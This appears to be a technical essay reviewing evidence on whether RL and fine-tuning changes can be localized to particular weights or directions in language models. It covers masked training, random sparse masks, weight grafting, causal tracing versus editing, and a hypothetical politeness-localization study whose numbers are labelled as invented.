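Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RL on mathematics and let only the weights in a mask change. To avoid hindsight, they chose the masks from the original model alone. One mask contained the principal weights, their proxy for the weights that matter most to the model, and another contained the small weights. They also included a random mask, matched layer by layer to their largest chosen mask.

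| Weights that could change | Share of weights | Average score, 320 steps | Average score, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Not principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The scores are averages over four mathematics tests, and the shares exclude the embedding layer and the output head. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their theory identifies the weights RL needs. The mask of small or non-principal weights beat the random mask by 0.9 points after 320 steps and by about 1.5 after 500.

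The individual test results make this look less secure. After 500 steps, the chosen mask scored 40.3 on the 2024 AIME competition and the random mask scored 34.7, while both averaged 64.4 on the other three tests. After 320 steps, the masks scored almost the same on that AIME and differed by about a point on the others. Zhu and colleagues averaged over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, but with only one training run per mask, we can't tell whether another run would rank the masks the same way.

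The principal mask did worst both times, and the model's answer probabilities moved away from the original model's more slowly than with the other masks. This fits the theory, but principal weights also tend to be large, so at the same learning rate, rounding may keep most of their changes from reaching the model that generates the answers.

The tables also omit the untrained model's scores, so readers can't calculate what share of the improvement each mask achieved. Training with a random mask containing 74% of the weights came within about two points of full training. This counts against the idea that RL depends on one particular set of weights, though a random mask that large would include most of any such set.

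### Training random weights

A much smaller random mask gives a stricter test. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* describes RLVR runs on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, using 20 random masks that each contained 1% of the weights. Nearly all of these runs matched or beat full training on school mathematics, harder mathematics or a name-sorting task. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as expected from random selection.

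The name refers to the 2018 lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match it if trained alone. Researchers had to search for that subnetwork, but in these RLVR runs almost any randomly chosen one worked. Random masks also did better than training the same number of weights in only the first or last layer, so it seems to help if the trainable weights are spread across the whole model.

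*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* bases its explanation on the small change in answer probabilities at each RL step. The gradients in one of the smaller models had an effective rank of about 44, which suggests that only a few dozen directions in weight space matter much at a time. If each of those directions involves weights throughout the model, any random set of somewhat more than 44 weights should be able to approximate the same step.

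But performance fell sharply when only about 0.01% of the weights could change. In the smaller models, this is still about 49,000 weights, more than a thousand times 44. The learning rate may explain the gap better. To a first approximation, an Adam step of size $\eta$ against a gradient $g_i$ lowers the loss by $\eta |g_i|$. A random share $p$ of the weights contributes about $p$ times the total, so

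$$\eta \sum_{\text{all}} |g_i| \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{p} \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

Training 1% of the weights should therefore need a learning rate 100 times as high. The rates in the experiments follow this estimate until the masks become very sparse:

| Share of weights trained | Learning rate by this estimate | Rate used, 0.5 billion weights | Rate used, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
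| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The scores collapse at about the point where the learning rate no longer rises enough to make up for the smaller number of trained weights. Higher rates may have made training unstable, since the paper reports that training broke down more often with random masks than without them. If so, the 0.01% limit comes from the difficulty of making large changes to a few weights, and is weak evidence of how many weights the skill requires.

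*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) had already reported much the same for SFT. Xu and Zhang trained randomly chosen weights in the query and value matrices of OPT, an older family of language models, on 11 language tasks. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, the average score was 70.2 with full fine-tuning, 70.9 when training 0.1% of the weights, and 66.7 when training 0.001%. Training the smallest fractions of weights worked best with learning rates of up to 0.1, and the models ended up farther from their starting point.

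These experiments used only 1,000 training examples per task. With all the training examples for MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, full fine-tuning of the same model reached 81.2, compared with 80.1 for a 0.1% mask and 72.2 for a 0.001% mask. Training a few random weights may be enough only when there isn't much to learn. The same concern applies to the RLVR runs, which lasted 100 to 150 steps. Some of the gains may also come from learning to put answers in the required format, which Qwen2.5-1.5B probably seldom did before these runs.

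Random weights don't always do well. In the Fisher information experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the most sensitive weights clearly outperformed random sets of the same size. The estimate above suggests how both results could be right. Sensitive weights tend to have larger gradients, so training them has more effect at a given learning rate, and random weights may work as well once the rate is high enough.

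Since several sets of weights with almost no overlap can support the same skill, none of them is its only possible location. The skill could still have a location in a particular trained model, because training could have put it in any one of those sets. But a random 1% of the weights is spread across every matrix, which would make it a strange kind of location.

### Copying a few trained weights into the original model

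Before the RL results, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) ran a proper sufficiency test on finished models in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on tasks such as recognizing whether a film review is positive. They then copied the trained values of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, into the original model without retraining them, a method they call grafting.

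On the film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fully fine-tuned model 92.3%. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fully fine-tuned model 88.0%. Guessing would score about 50% on QNLI, so the grafted model kept about 91% of the fine-tuned model's gain over chance.

Panigrahi and colleagues also compared their sets with two equally small sets, one of random weights and one of the weights that had changed the most. Both did much worse. This weakens the case for using an update mask to locate a function, because even the size of a change was a poor guide to which changes mattered.

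They found the successful sets by starting from the weights that had moved the most and adjusting the selection by gradient descent until the grafted model did well on the task. This search is itself a form of training. Specifying 8,500 positions among 85 million takes up to about 125,000 bits, around 600 times as many as the 13 trained numbers of Morris and colleagues occupy. Some of the skill might therefore come from the selection rather than from the values that fine-tuning gave those weights.

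A good control would be to run the same search on an update from an unrelated task. If the search could find 8,500 changes there that also taught the model to judge film reviews, the search itself would explain most of the original result. The comparison with random sets doesn't test this, because nobody optimized the random sets.

Panigrahi and colleagues provide better evidence of specificity. They fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and searched for a separate set of weights for each task. The sets hardly overlapped, and grafting one set helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. When they grafted together the sets for a group of tasks, they recovered around 70% of the improvement on those tasks, with little effect on unrelated ones.

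The results depended on the optimizer. Most of these experiments used SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, they found no small set of parameters that worked well unless they penalized the total movement of the weights. With eight tasks at once, AdamW produced separate sets. So the same skill can be easy or hard to localize depending on how the model learned it. RL runs on large language models normally use AdamW without such a penalty.

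*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) penalizes the size of the parameter set during the search and reports similar accuracy on twelve language tasks. Researchers could apply grafting to RL updates in the same way, with the search control added.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a function has a location, we would expect that location to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could output correctly.

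They located each fact by causal tracing, which works on activations. The model first completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Finally, they run the noisy prompt again while restoring the original activations at one token position in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

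$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A large effect suggests that those activations carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP output matrix, to replace the fact with a false one. They repeated the edit in different layers and measured how close each edit brought the probability of the false answer to 1.

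Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason causal tracing did not predict editing success is that Hase and colleagues found average success above 96% in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This also means that a successful edit in a layer is no evidence that the model stored the fact there. They report the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Tracing predicted success somewhat only when they changed the task to resemble causal tracing, and even then the choice of layer mattered much more.

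RL fine-tuning is also a form of model editing. If editing certain layers can change a fact the model recalls, even when tracing finds no sign of the fact in those layers, then an RL update can change a behaviour by changing weights that previously contributed little to it.

### Tests on directions instead of weights

The same tests apply to directions in the activations, which may be a more natural place to look for a function. The steering vectors of Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues serve as a sufficiency test. A single vector at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B achieved about 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Vectors at several other layers also did well, so layer 14 was sufficient but not unique.

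Minder and colleagues came closer to testing necessity when they replaced a fine-tuned model's activations along one direction. In two of three models, this hurt predictions only on the training data. That is a good sign that the effect was specific, because general damage to the model would have hurt predictions on ordinary text too.

### A study of the politeness weights

Suppose developers use RL to make a chat model more polite. The share of courteous replies rises from 30% to 90%, and 1.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights (20%) change in bf16. Researchers suspect that a small part of the update is responsible for the added politeness, and they want to test this.

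To measure courtesy reliably, they first collect 2,000 requests and have people rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Because raters may mistake long replies for courteous ones, they also compare replies of equal length. They use half of the requests to search for a candidate set of weights, using Panigrahi and colleagues' method, and keep the other half for the tests. The search returns 16 million weights, 1% of those that changed.

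These are the results that would count for and against the candidate, with invented numbers:

| Test | Intervention | Result for localization | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copy the 16 million new values into the original model | 85% courteous | 36% courteous |
| Necessity | Restore the 16 million old values in the trained model | 35% courteous | 88% courteous |
| Specificity | Test mathematics, coding and factual knowledge after each intervention | Scores stay within a point | Mathematics falls from 80% to 60% |
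| Control | Repeat the interventions with 20 matched sets of other changed weights | Politeness hardly moves | The other sets work as well as the candidate |

The results would support localization if copying the candidate recovered 92% of the improvement and restoring its old values lost 92%. If copying it recovered 85% but restoring its old values still left 88%, the candidate and the rest of the update could each produce most of the improvement in politeness. An auditor who restored the candidate's old values would then be wrong to think that the behaviour had gone.

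The specificity test is needed because a badly damaged model may lose its courtesy along with its general ability to write sensible replies. The researchers should also check whether the restored model can still be polite when a user asks. If it can, the candidate controls how readily the model is polite, but the ability to be polite lies at least partly outside the candidate.

Researchers can test whether the search itself created the result by repeating it on an update of similar size from RL on mathematics. If that search also finds 16 million changes that make the original model polite, the first set of changes is weak evidence of what the politeness training did. If it fails, the values of the changes matter as well as their positions.

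Next, the researchers apply the same rotation to the residual stream's basis in both models, using 32-bit numbers so that rounding doesn't interfere. Both models behave as before. The researchers then repeat the search among the rotated entries, again allowing 16 million, and do this for several rotations. They need a new search because the original candidate changes, if carried over exactly, would have the same effect in any basis and so prove nothing.

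If every search leads to the same few heads and neurons, politeness is located in them rather than in single weights, and that location doesn't depend on the axes. If the searches succeed equally well but lead to different heads and neurons each time, a sufficient change can be described in many ways, and the original 16 million weights were only one of them. If a small set works only along the stored axes, that would support the view that individual weights matter.

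So far, the researchers have tested only the update. Functional localization also requires that the rest of the network does not perform the function. Suppose the candidate lies in four attention heads. The researchers replace the output of every other head and MLP layer, one at a time, with its average over many prompts, so that it no longer responds to the request. If none of these replacements affected politeness more than other abilities, that would be evidence for localization. If replacing the output of an MLP layer that the update had not changed made the replies curt but left mathematics and coding intact, the four heads would be part of a larger mechanism, perhaps the part that activates it.

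If the changed weights are scattered across every matrix, no experiment on them could show that the function is localized. Each head and neuron that uses a changed weight also uses thousands of unchanged ones, so the changed weights don't form a separate part of the network to which the function could belong.

As a last test, the researchers could repeat the politeness training with the candidate weights frozen. If the new model stayed at 40% courteous, training could not easily produce politeness by changing other weights instead. If it reached 90% again, training could produce politeness without changing the candidate weights, as the random-mask results suggest. In that case, the earlier findings would still hold for the first model, but an auditor could not use its list of politeness weights to inspect the second.
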